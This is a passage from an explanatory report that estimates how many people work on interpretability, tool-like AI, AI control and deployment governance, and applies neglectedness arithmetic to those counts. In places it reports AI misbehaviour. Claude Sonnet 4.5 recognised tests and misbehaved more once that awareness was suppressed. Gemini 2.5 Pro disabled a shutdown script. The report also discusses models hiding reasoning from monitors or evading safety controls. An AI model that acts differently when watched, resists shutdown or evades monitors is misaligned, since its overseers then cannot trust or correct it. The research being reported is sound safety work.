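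The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single pattern from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 patterns fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of *x* also did worse than those trained on *x* itself, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the task needed.

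The sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by showing that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently. A classifier could therefore tell them apart by things like closing brackets rather than by harmfulness. The team fixed this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probes. But simpler methods might have found the same flaw.

A single task is not much evidence against a whole technique, and Smith and colleagues said they wouldn't have changed direction for this result alone. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025), who had been testing sparse autoencoders as classifiers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that earlier successes were single examples, compared with simpler methods at "varying levels of rigor". In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they reported that sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat the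 simple methods even under difficult conditions, and that their results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post. Other groups got poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to make models forget things or to steer their behaviour. The DeepMind team deprioritised basic research on them and speculated that the field had over-invested.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

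By July 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, no longer expected anyone to reverse-engineer a model completely, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda. The team set out its new approach that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, find a measurable task on today's models to use as a proxy, and try the simplest methods first.

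Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model for misbehaviour, the rate had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. A five-person team led by Jack Lindsey looked for the pattern of activations that went with "this is a test" and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They got the best version of the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. (The pattern might also have contained something that caused misbehaviour directly, though the DeepMind team doubts it.)

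Another investigation needed no access to the model's internals. DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some mathematics problems. This looked like the self-preservation that people worry about in power-seeking systems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

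The team still works on its older tools. Three weeks after publishing its new approach, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a second public set of sparse autoencoders and related tools. It has also searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for odd behaviour, and found some awareness of being tested and some apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

Anthropic has continued to do more open-ended work. Lindsey, whose team helped audit Claude Opus 4.5, prefers to explore a strange behaviour first and look for a measurable task afterwards. In spring 2026 Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of how Claude represents emotions.

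### Does a disappointing method mean a crowded field?

The experiments measured how well sparse autoencoders worked, which is a matter of tractability. They don't show diminishing returns, where so many people had worked on the method that newcomers had little left to find. Even if only five people had ever worked on sparse autoencoders, linear probes would still have beaten them.

Having many researchers may still have made things worse in a different way. Google DeepMind says its team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little from the first six months, because it measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations instead of what anyone could do with them. If many groups rely on the same measure, another group will mostly repeat the same mistake. But a larger field can also find out sooner that a method doesn't work. It took several groups working on different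 tasks to make the negative results convincing.

The team does use neglectedness to choose projects. It thinks a researcher can currently achieve much more by studying models that reason in writing than by studying sparse autoencoders, because fewer people have studied them. A headcount for the whole field can't help with this comparison, since both topics are within interpretability. The team also argues that the next interpretability researcher should probably be more pragmatic, because many people in the field already prefer curiosity-driven research. But it finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

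Some people think the change is a mistake. One reader of the DeepMind post argued that nobody could have predicted how the most important scientific discoveries would be used, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that studying a model's internals takes more resources than studying its behaviour, so if both have to compete on the same practical tasks, the projects that continue will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work, but its members disagree about how much.

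## How much effort goes into limited and tool-like AI systems?

Perhaps 40 to 300 people work on limiting what AI systems can do or on building systems that act less like agents, roughly a ninth to a third of the corresponding estimates for interpretability. Funding is growing faster than the number of people, and most of the new money is going to one organisation in Montreal. But safer systems reduce the danger of power-seeking only if people use them, and it isn't clear that people will.

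### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. An overview on LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, or what a system can do in the world. LawZero wants to limit goal-directedness and affordances while making intelligence as high as possible, so Scientist AI would have extensive knowledge but no goals of its own.

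The fullest account is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which attributes unintended goals to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate human writing, which reflects human drives, and post-training then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

Their first change is to use software to turn most texts, before training, into records that somebody said something, with the source and date. A story in which a robot begs not to be switched off would become the fact that a certain novelist wrote those words. The model would have to explain why a novelist might write them, and would have no reason to imitate the robot. Only things like measurements, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate would be written as plain factual statements.

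Training then aims at a single target. Given a question *y* and a context *x*, the predictor *Q* should satisfy

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

where *D* is the converted data. The right-hand side is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from some prior beliefs and updating on all of *D*. Nothing that happens after the predictor gives an answer feeds back into its training, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Suppose instead that a developer trained a system to forecast bank runs and kept whichever version proved most accurate after publication. That could favour a version whose alarming forecasts cause the runs they predict.

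The last part is a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates the probability of a given harm if it answers (*p*₁) and if it stays silent (*p*₀). It withholds the answer if

ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] > *α*

where people choose the threshold *α*. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the left-hand side is about 4.6, so a threshold of 3 would block the answer. LawZero also wants to check the actions of other companies' agents in this way.

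Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind the guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If that took 20 particular errors, each independent and with a 50% chance of occurring, about one predictor in a million would make them all. But errors with a common cause are much more likely to occur together, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that training creates no such cause.

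The proof doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor or mistakes caused by too little data. The paper also specifies what the data conversion must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for it.

### LawZero's staff, money and papers

LawZero looks very small in the 2025 counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives it 10 FTEs, and Arb Research estimates that 1 to 10 people work on Scientist AI, with two outputs. One output is the original proposal. The other, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, may not belong in the count, because it is about "AI scientist" systems, which automate research and have little in common with Bengio's design except the name. But the survey period ended in November 2025, when LawZero was less than six months old.

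LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). In September the Canadian and German governments awarded it C$300 million (US$216 million), according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026). LawZero (2026) announced the award as "up to" C$300 million, so the final sum could be lower.

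The full amount would be about seven times LawZero's starting budget, and more than Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. If LawZero spent it over five years, it would have about $43 million a year, roughly double its original rate. Not all of the money will pay for researchers. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports plans for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA has also donated computing resources.

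So far LawZero has mostly published arguments for Scientist AI: the original proposal, the overview and the safety paper. Of the safety paper's 16 authors, ten list LawZero as an affiliation and four list Arb Research, so Arb's survey isn't entirely independent of LawZero. LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models. Researchers blanked out a model's activations at one sentence, or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances during training, so a model might be able to work out that it is being trained. These experiments tell us about current models, but they don't show that Scientist AI would work.

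### Guaranteed-safe AI

Another approach is to use an untrusted AI but accept only outputs that come with a proof of safety. Suppose an AI designs the software for an insulin pump. People write a specification, such as "blood sugar never falls below this level", and a mathematical model of how the body responds to insulin. The AI must supply the software with a proof, or at least a numerical guarantee, that it meets the specification in that model. A separate program checks the proof.

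The checker would reject a design without a valid proof even if the AI were hostile, so nobody needs to know the AI's goals. The same method could also provide a "gatekeeper" that lets a dangerous system take only actions that are provably safe.

The specification and the model are both hard to get right. A body's response to insulin is already difficult to describe, and nobody knows how to write "don't manipulate voters" as a formula or model a society well enough to check a plan against it. A proof also covers only the world as modelled, so a patient with an unusual metabolism could still come to harm.

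In its survey, Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time workers are working on guaranteed-safe AI. It lists five outputs: two benchmarks, a workshop report, an essay and a set of software tools. One of the benchmarks tests how well AI can write programs along with proofs that they are correct.

ARIA, a British government agency that backs high-risk research, is an important funder. Its Safeguarded AI programme started with a budget of £59 million, yet *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only one full-time-equivalent worker at ARIA. The low figure is understandable because ARIA pays teams elsewhere to do the research, and a count by employer lists those people under their universities and companies or leaves them out.

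### Narrow systems and missing knowledge

A narrow system is good at one job and bad at most others. Many people build narrow systems, such as programs that read X-rays, but nobody counts these developers as safety researchers. Making a narrow system as good at its job as a general one is harder. *On the creation of narrow AI*, a 2025 paper that Arb Research files under interpretability, describes two obstacles. A network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill, and a general network doesn't store each skill in one place, so researchers can't cleanly remove the skills they don't want.

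A more modest option is a general model without the most dangerous knowledge. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses its knowledge of, say, virology or hacking, which is much cheaper than training a new model. Data filtering removes material on such subjects from the training data. Other researchers try to make the missing knowledge hard to restore in open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

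Preventing power-seeking is only one reason to remove knowledge from a model. A model that can't hack would struggle to escape from its developer's computers, and one that knows nothing about its safety controls would find them harder to evade. Removing virology mainly protects against people who would misuse the model. The method may also work less well than it appears to. Arb Research cites a critique, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, and its list of outputs includes *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, on whether the process can be reversed.

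These are the survey's figures for the whole lever:

| Approach | FTEs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 10–50 | 18 |
| Data filtering | 10–50 | 4 |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | 10–100 | 5 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | 2 |
| Total | 41–310 | 34 |

The total counts some work twice. For example, one paper on data filtering also appears under open-weight models, and LawZero appears under both guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI. But the true figure could still be higher. According to the *Methodology* page, the absence of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence about their relevance. The survey also omits most work on capability restraint, which accounts for part of the gap between this lever and interpretability.

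This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI were clearly within the survey's scope, and the reviewers found seven outputs for the two combined, compared with 44 for sparse coding alone.

### Would companies pay for this?

Some people think commercial incentives lead companies to neglect limited and tool-like AI systems, even if those systems would be better for everyone else. The leading AI companies are trying to build general agents, because an agent that can do a whole job is worth more to customers than a system that only answers questions. A company that has committed to agents has little reason to pay for research into a rival design.

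The funding fits this story fairly well. Arb Research names AI companies among the funders of unlearning and data filtering, which make a company's existing product safer. For Scientist AI it names ARIA, the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. None of these sells AI models. (NVIDIA is a partial exception, but it sells chips to all sides and can profit whichever design wins.)

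There is also demand for agents. Someone who wants an AI to answer emails and book flights needs an agent; even a very well-informed predictor would not be enough. Patriquin quotes an insurance technology group on "the rapid diffusion of agentic AI", which had created a new problem for commercial insurers.

But the same facts support the opposite conclusion. If customers want agents, then perhaps few people work on alternatives because few people would use them. (Neglect can be a warning as well as an opportunity.)

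One worry is that tools are less useful than agents. LawZero replies that much of what people hope for from AI doesn't need an agent. A good predictor could forecast events and suggest hypotheses, and LawZero (2025) mentions drug discovery as a use. This is a decent reply for science, where people can run the experiments themselves, but a weaker one for tasks that people want done without their involvement.

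The second worry is that somebody will turn the tool into an agent, much as several harmless programs could together run a company. This would take only a few lines of code that repeatedly query the predictor for the action that would most raise profits, then carry it out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't rule this out. They propose putting any agency in separate code that people can inspect, and having the predictor check each action for harm. That is better than having goals hidden inside a network, but the check protects people only if builders keep it, and somebody who wants a ruthless profit-maximiser can delete it.

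A more basic objection is that even if a safe tool worked well, a company that switched to it might lose customers to a competitor that didn't. LawZero first aims to build a guardrail that attaches to existing models, so companies wouldn't have to switch. It is considering partnerships with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian model developer.

Companies may have their own reasons to buy a guardrail. Major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses from AI, so a firm that uses agents may have to bear them itself. One market research firm expects sales of AI trust and security products to reach US$21 billion by 2035, though such forecasts deserve little weight. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

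The guardrail plan is the most convincing reply to the adoption objection, but it changes what LawZero is offering. A predictor that replaces agents limits what AI systems can do, while one used as a guardrail watches an agent and blocks its dangerous actions without changing its abilities or goals. Like AI control, the guardrail acts on the agent's circumstances. If adoption goes the way LawZero now expects, some of the effort counted here should be counted as work on agents' circumstances instead.

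### What can research do about adoption?

Suppose a guardrail prevents half the harm from any agent that uses it, and 5% of agents use it. It then prevents 2.5% of the total harm. This assumes that all agents are equally dangerous, though the most reckless developers may be the last to install it. Research that raised its effectiveness from 50% to 60% would prevent another 0.5% of the total. Raising adoption from 5% to 15% would prevent another 5%, ten times as much. On these numbers, another researcher would prevent more harm by working on adoption than by only improving the safety of the design.

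Researchers can affect adoption, however, because it depends partly on how annoying the guardrail is. For example, an agent might take 200 harmless actions to finish a job. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 harmless action in 100, and its mistakes are independent, the agent has only a 13% chance of finishing without an interruption. Most customers would switch that guardrail off. If it wrongly blocks only 1 in 10,000, the chance is 98%, and customers might hardly notice it.

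Research can also produce safeguards for governments to require. A regulator can't sensibly order companies to install a guardrail that exists only as a mathematical argument, and an insurer can't offer a discount for one until somebody has measured how much harm it prevents. For both purposes, a working prototype with published error rates, which LawZero can now afford to build, would probably be more useful than a stronger proof.

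## How much effort goes into AI control and the governance of deployment?

AI control is probably the smallest of the five kinds of work, with between a dozen and a hundred people. Deployment governance looks far bigger. Almost 500 people work on AI policy, governance and advocacy, but at most a quarter of them work at organisations that write or enforce rules for AI. Both kinds of work act on an AI system's circumstances, as LawZero's guardrail would.

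### Three counts of AI control

People who work on AI control look for ways to watch and limit a model that may have bad goals, and they test whether these safeguards would work if the model tried to cause harm.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only two organisations under "AI control": Redwood Research, with 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and Luthien, with one. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 50 FTEs work on control and lists 22 outputs. In July 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong estimated that 5 to 6% of technical safety staff work on control, or about 40 of the 750 people at established organisations and research groups. The estimate rises to about 100 of 1,500 when it includes independent researchers, people on fellowships and university safety groups.

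The count of 11 is almost certainly too low, because McAleese gave each organisation a single label. Arb Research lists a control team at Anthropic, led by Ethan Perez, and a "Loss of Control" team at Google DeepMind. It also names OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute as doing this research. McAleese counts 135 technical staff across these four employers, but none in the control category.

Nobody has published the share of those 135 who work on control. If it were one in ten, the total would be about 25 people instead of 11. If it were one in five, the total would be 38, close to the July figure of 40. That match is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates, because the July estimate also started from McAleese's tables, with adjustments its writer thought reasonable.

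A smaller error in the other direction comes from counting all ten people at Redwood as control researchers, regardless of what they work on. One of the 22 outputs on Arb Research's list is an essay by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt on whether AI companies will produce convincing arguments that their systems are safe. The essay is closer to policy analysis than to building safeguards.

### Control compared with alignment

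In the July estimate, 20 to 25% of technical safety staff work on alignment, not counting interpretability. That is about 180 of the 750 and 300 of the 1,500. These figures fit reasonably well with Paul Christiano's guess that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, although he counted some interpretability.

Alignment has 4.5 times as many people as control on the smaller base and three times as many on the larger one. The writer used these numbers to argue that the gap should be wider. Another 530 of the 750 people work on something else, such as interpretability or evaluations.

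The percentages are slightly inexact. Forty out of 750 is 5.3%, but 100 out of 1,500 is 6.7%, which is outside the stated range. Taken literally, the figures imply that the 750 people outside established organisations include 60 working on control and 120 working on alignment, or only two people on alignment for each one on control. That would make control unusually popular among newcomers and independents. But this inference depends on a few round numbers, and if the 100 were really 80, the ratio would be three to one.

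AI control receives a small share of funding, as it does of staff. Redwood's grant of more than $70 million is roughly 7% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Other groups also work on control, so the field's share of funding may be somewhat higher than its share of people.

### Where does AI control stop?

Arb Research lists two related kinds of work separately from control. Safeguards, with more than 100 FTEs, covers filters and monitors that run alongside a model and block harmful behaviour. In chain-of-thought monitoring, which has 10 to 100 FTEs, people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of deception. Adding both to control would give a total of 115 to 250 or more FTEs.

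Most of the big AI companies fund safeguards, and much of this work is about misuse. A filter that stops customers from getting instructions for a weapon does little about a model that seeks power for itself. But some of the tools could help with both problems. For example, one output listed under safeguards is a method for summarising what a model does when it operates a computer, which could help a reviewer catch a criminal user or a misbehaving model without reading everything.

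Chain-of-thought monitoring fits better under control, because it is meant to detect misconduct by the model itself. The reviewers evidently found the boundary hard to draw too, since they list the same study, on whether models can hide their reasoning from a monitor, under both headings. Adding the two estimates would therefore count some people twice.

McAleese divides the work differently again, listing "AI security" (21 people at five organisations) and chain-of-thought monitoring (four people at one organisation) separately from control. Counting both as control would raise its total from 11 people to 36, still without including anyone at the big AI companies.

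Control also overlaps with governance. At least seven of Arb Research's 22 control outputs are about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An engineer might write one to find weak points in a company's safeguards, and a regulator might require one before the company can release a model.

### Who works on deployment governance?

McAleese's non-technical table has 489 FTEs at 45 organisations. Its own categories don't separate governments from think tanks, since both often appear under "governance". Regrouping the organisations by type gives a clearer view:

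| Type of organisation | FTEs | Largest employers |
|---|---|---|
| Research and policy institutes | 290 | Centre for the Governance of AI (40), Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
| Government and similar bodies | 100 | European AI Office (50), UK AI Security Institute (25) |
| Advocacy groups | 79 | Pause AI (20), The Future Society (18) |
| Governance teams at AI companies | 20 | OpenAI (10), Google DeepMind (10) |

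The government row includes 15 people at two Chinese bodies that may not strictly be government offices. The research row is a mixture that includes 20 forecasters at Epoch AI, 15 people at Coefficient Giving, and several groups that study the long-term future in general.

Few of the 489 people write or enforce rules for AI systems in use. The European AI Office is the only organisation in the table whose job includes enforcing binding law on AI companies, and its 50 people are a tenth of the total. Adding the other government bodies, the company teams and the two people at AI Standards Labs brings the count to 122, or a quarter of the total, but this is generous because some of those people surely spend their time on other things.

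The other three quarters may still affect the rules. Legislators often borrow ideas from think tanks, and a law may never pass without a campaign. But an extra researcher at an institute and an extra inspector at a regulator do different jobs, even though each would count equally toward the total of 489.

The table also leaves out some of the people who write and enforce rules. Arb Research lists two sets of legal obligations for five leading developers: California's SB 53, which applies to all five, and the European Union's code of practice, which applies to all but Meta, and to xAI only in part. Yet the table includes no Californian officials. It also includes no governance staff at Anthropic, Meta or xAI, though each has published a framework for managing the risks of its models.

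McAleese's table of technical staff includes 100 people at organisations that mainly evaluate models: 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. Although they don't write the rules, they belong under deployment governance here, because a law that requires a test before release is useless unless somebody can run the test. Including them would bring deployment governance to almost 600 people.

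### What do the official bodies have to work with?

McAleese counts 75 staff, 50 of them technical, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best resourced of the official bodies in the count. These figures are too low for 2026. DSIT, the British ministry responsible for science and technology, says AISI has grown to over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI gives the same staff figure and also has policy, operations and strategy teams. McAleese's technical count is therefore about half the current number. It may have been too low from the start, or AISI may have hired quickly since. Correcting this entry would add about 8% to the count for the whole technical field.

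Its funding is also fairly secure. DSIT budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*). If the institute receives all of it by 2029/30, its budget for those four years will rise by half, from £240 million to £360 million.

Even £60 million a year is around £600,000 for each technical employee. Much of that must go on things other than their salaries, such as computing, other staff and outside research. (Arb Research names the institute as a funder of work on unlearning and lie detection, among other things.)

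Not all of this is about power-seeking. The same British announcement included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence projects, and the institute itself studies misuse of AI as well as models that misbehave on their own. It can't give companies orders and tests models under access agreements with their developers, so it depends on their cooperation.

The European AI Office has legal powers but, by McAleese's count, only 50 staff working on the subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has 10, which is very few for the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. Both figures could be as inaccurate as the British one was.

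### Research on AI systems already in use

Headcounts don't show what people study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) instead counts papers, covering 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities.

The researchers searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight", then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, or about one in eight. Universities had contributed to 795 of them and companies to 383. A language model then sorted the papers into eight categories.

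Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, two of the eight categories. They gave consistently low priority to policy and governance and to the risks of products in use. There was also very little research on the safety of AI agents, though companies have released many more agents since the data ended. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities.

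Even the papers on testing and evaluation were mostly about models before release. When the researchers had two AI models sort these papers, only about 15 to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The range is wide because the AI models could not classify many of the papers.

Strauss and colleagues then searched the whole collection for words connected with eight kinds of risk or use that matter once a system is on the market. These are the adjusted numbers of papers:

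| Area | Universities | Companies | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Influence on users and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together these areas account for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. These are the study's headline figures, and they are shares of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Applying the last column to each row suggests that about 110 of the papers in these areas are safety research, or roughly 16% of all safety papers on the adjusted count.

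The keyword search also doesn't separate studies of real products from other research. It would count a laboratory test of how well a model answers medical questions under medicine, even if no hospital had ever used the model. It might also miss a study of how millions of people use a chatbot, because the study might contain none of the keywords.

Most of the table has little to do with power-seeking. A chatbot that invents a legal case or copies a newspaper article is a nuisance and sometimes expensive, but it isn't trying to gain power. The row closest to deployment governance, which covers audits, standards and published descriptions of models, accounts for 22 of about 5,100 papers, or 0.4%. Strauss and colleagues also found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which are among the most common safeguards in real products.

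That is strong evidence that leading companies and universities publish little on these subjects, but weaker evidence about the effort as a whole. The sample leaves out papers written entirely by people at nonprofits and government institutes, where much of the work happens. Papers from Redwood and the Centre for the Governance of AI are included only if they have a co-author at one of the eleven institutions. AI control is also not one of the eight categories, so a paper on it would be filed under alignment, testing or agents.

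Companies may also know a good deal that they don't publish, because they have records of how customers use their models and what goes wrong, which outsiders rarely see. Strauss and colleagues, who belong to a project that campaigns for more disclosure, think companies withhold this information partly because it could be used against them in court. If companies are withholding it, a count of papers understates their own work on deployed systems, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

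### All the counts together

The table below collects the estimates for all five kinds of work, most of them from 2025. The low figures use the narrowest definition or the most cautious estimate, and the high figures use the widest. Adding up the rows wouldn't give an accurate total, because some people are counted in more than one row and others, such as the 100 evaluators, aren't counted in any.

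| Kind of work | Lever | Low (FTEs) | High (FTEs) | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal shaping | Goals | about 30 | more than 500 | From work aimed directly at superintelligent AI to all post-training teams |
| Interpretability | More than one | 122 | 934 | From ten organisations with that label to the top of the ranges for 14 overlapping agendas |
| Limited and tool-like AI | Capabilities | 41 | 310 | From the bottom to the top of the ranges for five agendas |
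| AI control | Circumstances | 5 | 100 | From the bottom of Arb Research's range to the wider July 2026 estimate |
| Deployment governance | Circumstances | 50 | 489 | From the European AI Office alone to everyone in the non-technical table |

AI control has the lowest figure in both columns, so it looks small under either definition. But it belongs to the same lever as deployment governance, and together they have 55 to 589 people working on AI systems' circumstances, compared with 41 to 310 working on limiting their capabilities. Someone choosing the most neglected option would therefore pick AI control if they compared kinds of work, but capabilities if they compared these two levers.

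## When does a small effort on a lever mean that more would do more good?

AI control has the fewest people of the five kinds of work, but that alone doesn't make it the best place for the next researcher. If returns diminish the way funders usually assume, one more person does more good on control than on alignment unless alignment is more than 4.5 times as valuable. Under other plausible assumptions about how returns diminish, the threshold is about 2 or about 20, and different headcounts can move it further.

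### Importance times tractability times neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky developed the three-factor framework around 2013, at the project that later became Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a formal version in late 2014, according to the forum entry *ITN framework*, and 80,000 Hours uses that version:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra dollar)

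The terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in effort" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. For researchers, the unit is an extra person instead of an extra dollar.

Suppose a problem gets $10 million a year, solving it completely would do 1,000 units of good, and 10% more money would solve another 1% of it. Importance is 10 units per percent solved, tractability is 0.1, and neglectedness is 10% per extra $1 million. Multiplying the three gives 10 units of good for the next $1 million.

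The same thing in calculus is a little tidier. If *V* is the good from solving the whole problem and *p*(*x*) is the share that effort *x* solves, then a little more effort is worth *V* *p*′(*x*) per unit. Multiplying and dividing by *x* gives

*V* × [*x* *p*′(*x*)] × (1/*x*)

and the three parts are again importance, tractability and neglectedness.

People often measure tractability by asking what doubling the effort would achieve, but this can misjudge the value of a smaller increase. A commenter on *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises the framework, imagined villagers who each receive $2,000. A third $1,000 would give each of them 3 more units of wellbeing, and a fourth would give 2. Ending their poverty would be worth 15 units. Doubling the amount to $4,000 therefore solves a third of the problem, and $1,000 is half of that doubling, so the formula gives 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 =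 2.5 units for the next $1,000. The right answer is 3, because the formula averages the next $1,000 with a later, less useful $1,000. This matters less if we ask about a 5% increase, which for a field of 40 people means two hires.

### Is neglectedness a separate factor?

If the three parts cancel, it's fair to wonder why anyone would split them up. *Against neglectedness* compares the procedure to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros, which doesn't change the answer or help to find it.

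A related objection is that neglectedness is only one of the things that make a problem tractable. In everyday speech, a problem is tractable if an extra dollar makes a lot of progress on it. If we knew what share of the problem an extra dollar would solve, we could multiply that share by the problem's importance to get the value of the dollar, without considering neglectedness separately. The effort already going into the problem would matter only because it affects that share, as do political opposition and the number of parties who have to agree.

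Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has therefore used a different version. Its researchers define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra unit of resources. They first rank problems by importance divided by present effort. Then they imagine that each problem gets the same effort, consider everything else that affects tractability, and judge whether those differences are big enough to overturn the ranking. This makes the concepts clearer, but it doesn't produce a single score, and it still assumes that returns diminish.

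The usual defence of the original version is practical. Hardly anyone has a useful intuition about what $1,000 would do for AI safety. It is a bit easier to guess what would happen if the field had twice as many people, and we can at least try to count how many it has now. The split is worth making only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and sometimes they aren't. For example, if a control team can say that ten more people would let it test safeguards at one more AI company, a funder can compare that directly with what an alignment team would do with ten more people, without counting the people in either field.

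Dividing by present effort also gives misleading results when present effort is close to zero. If helping one poor person who gets no aid counts as a cause, that cause is infinitely neglected, even though helping a neighbour who gets some aid would do just as much good. The reply is that the formula is meant for additions that are small compared with present effort. That is reasonable for a field of 40 people, but less so for a field of two, where even one more person is a large addition.

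### What a logarithmic curve implies

To get any further we need a curve. The usual choice is that *x* people working on a lever do a total amount of good equal to *w* ln *x*, where *w* is a constant for that lever. Each doubling of staff then adds the same amount, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The next person adds

*w*/*x*

so a field twice as large gives half as much for each addition. Tractability on this curve is the same at every level of effort. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* makes the converse point: anyone who treats importance and tractability as fixed numbers, whatever the effort, has already assumed logarithmic returns.

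Now suppose we could divide a fixed number of people between two levers. If the next person would do more on one of them, we should move somebody there, and keep going until

*w*₁/*x*₁ = *w*₂/*x*₂

At that point, staff are divided in proportion to the *w*s. If alignment has three times the *w* of control, it should have three quarters of the people. This split doesn't depend on present effort, which determines only the direction in which we should move people to reach it.

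So importance matters more than the slogan "choose neglected causes" suggests, although *w* is strictly importance multiplied by tractability. A field with a tenth of another field's staff may still have too many people if its *w* is a twentieth of the other's.

### Alignment and AI control in numbers

By the July 2026 estimate, 180 people work on alignment and 40 on control. The next person would add *w*ₐ/180 on alignment or *w*꜀/40 on control, so control is the better addition unless *w*ₐ is more than 4.5 times *w*꜀. A ratio of 4.5 means that if the two fields had equal numbers of people, one more alignment researcher would do 4.5 times as much good as one more control researcher.

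If alignment is three times as valuable in this sense, the next 20 recruits should all go to control, bringing it to 60 people, a third of alignment's 180. After that, three of every four recruits should go to alignment.

Returns may diminish faster or more slowly than this. A more general assumption is that the next person adds *w*/*x*ᵏ. The logarithmic case is *k* = 1, and crowding matters more as *k* rises. The threshold becomes the ratio of the headcounts raised to the power *k*, and staff are best divided in proportion to *w* to the power 1/*k*.

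| *k* | Threshold with 180 and 40 people | Threshold with 500 and 11 people | Best split of 220 people if alignment is 3 times as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 198 alignment, 22 control |
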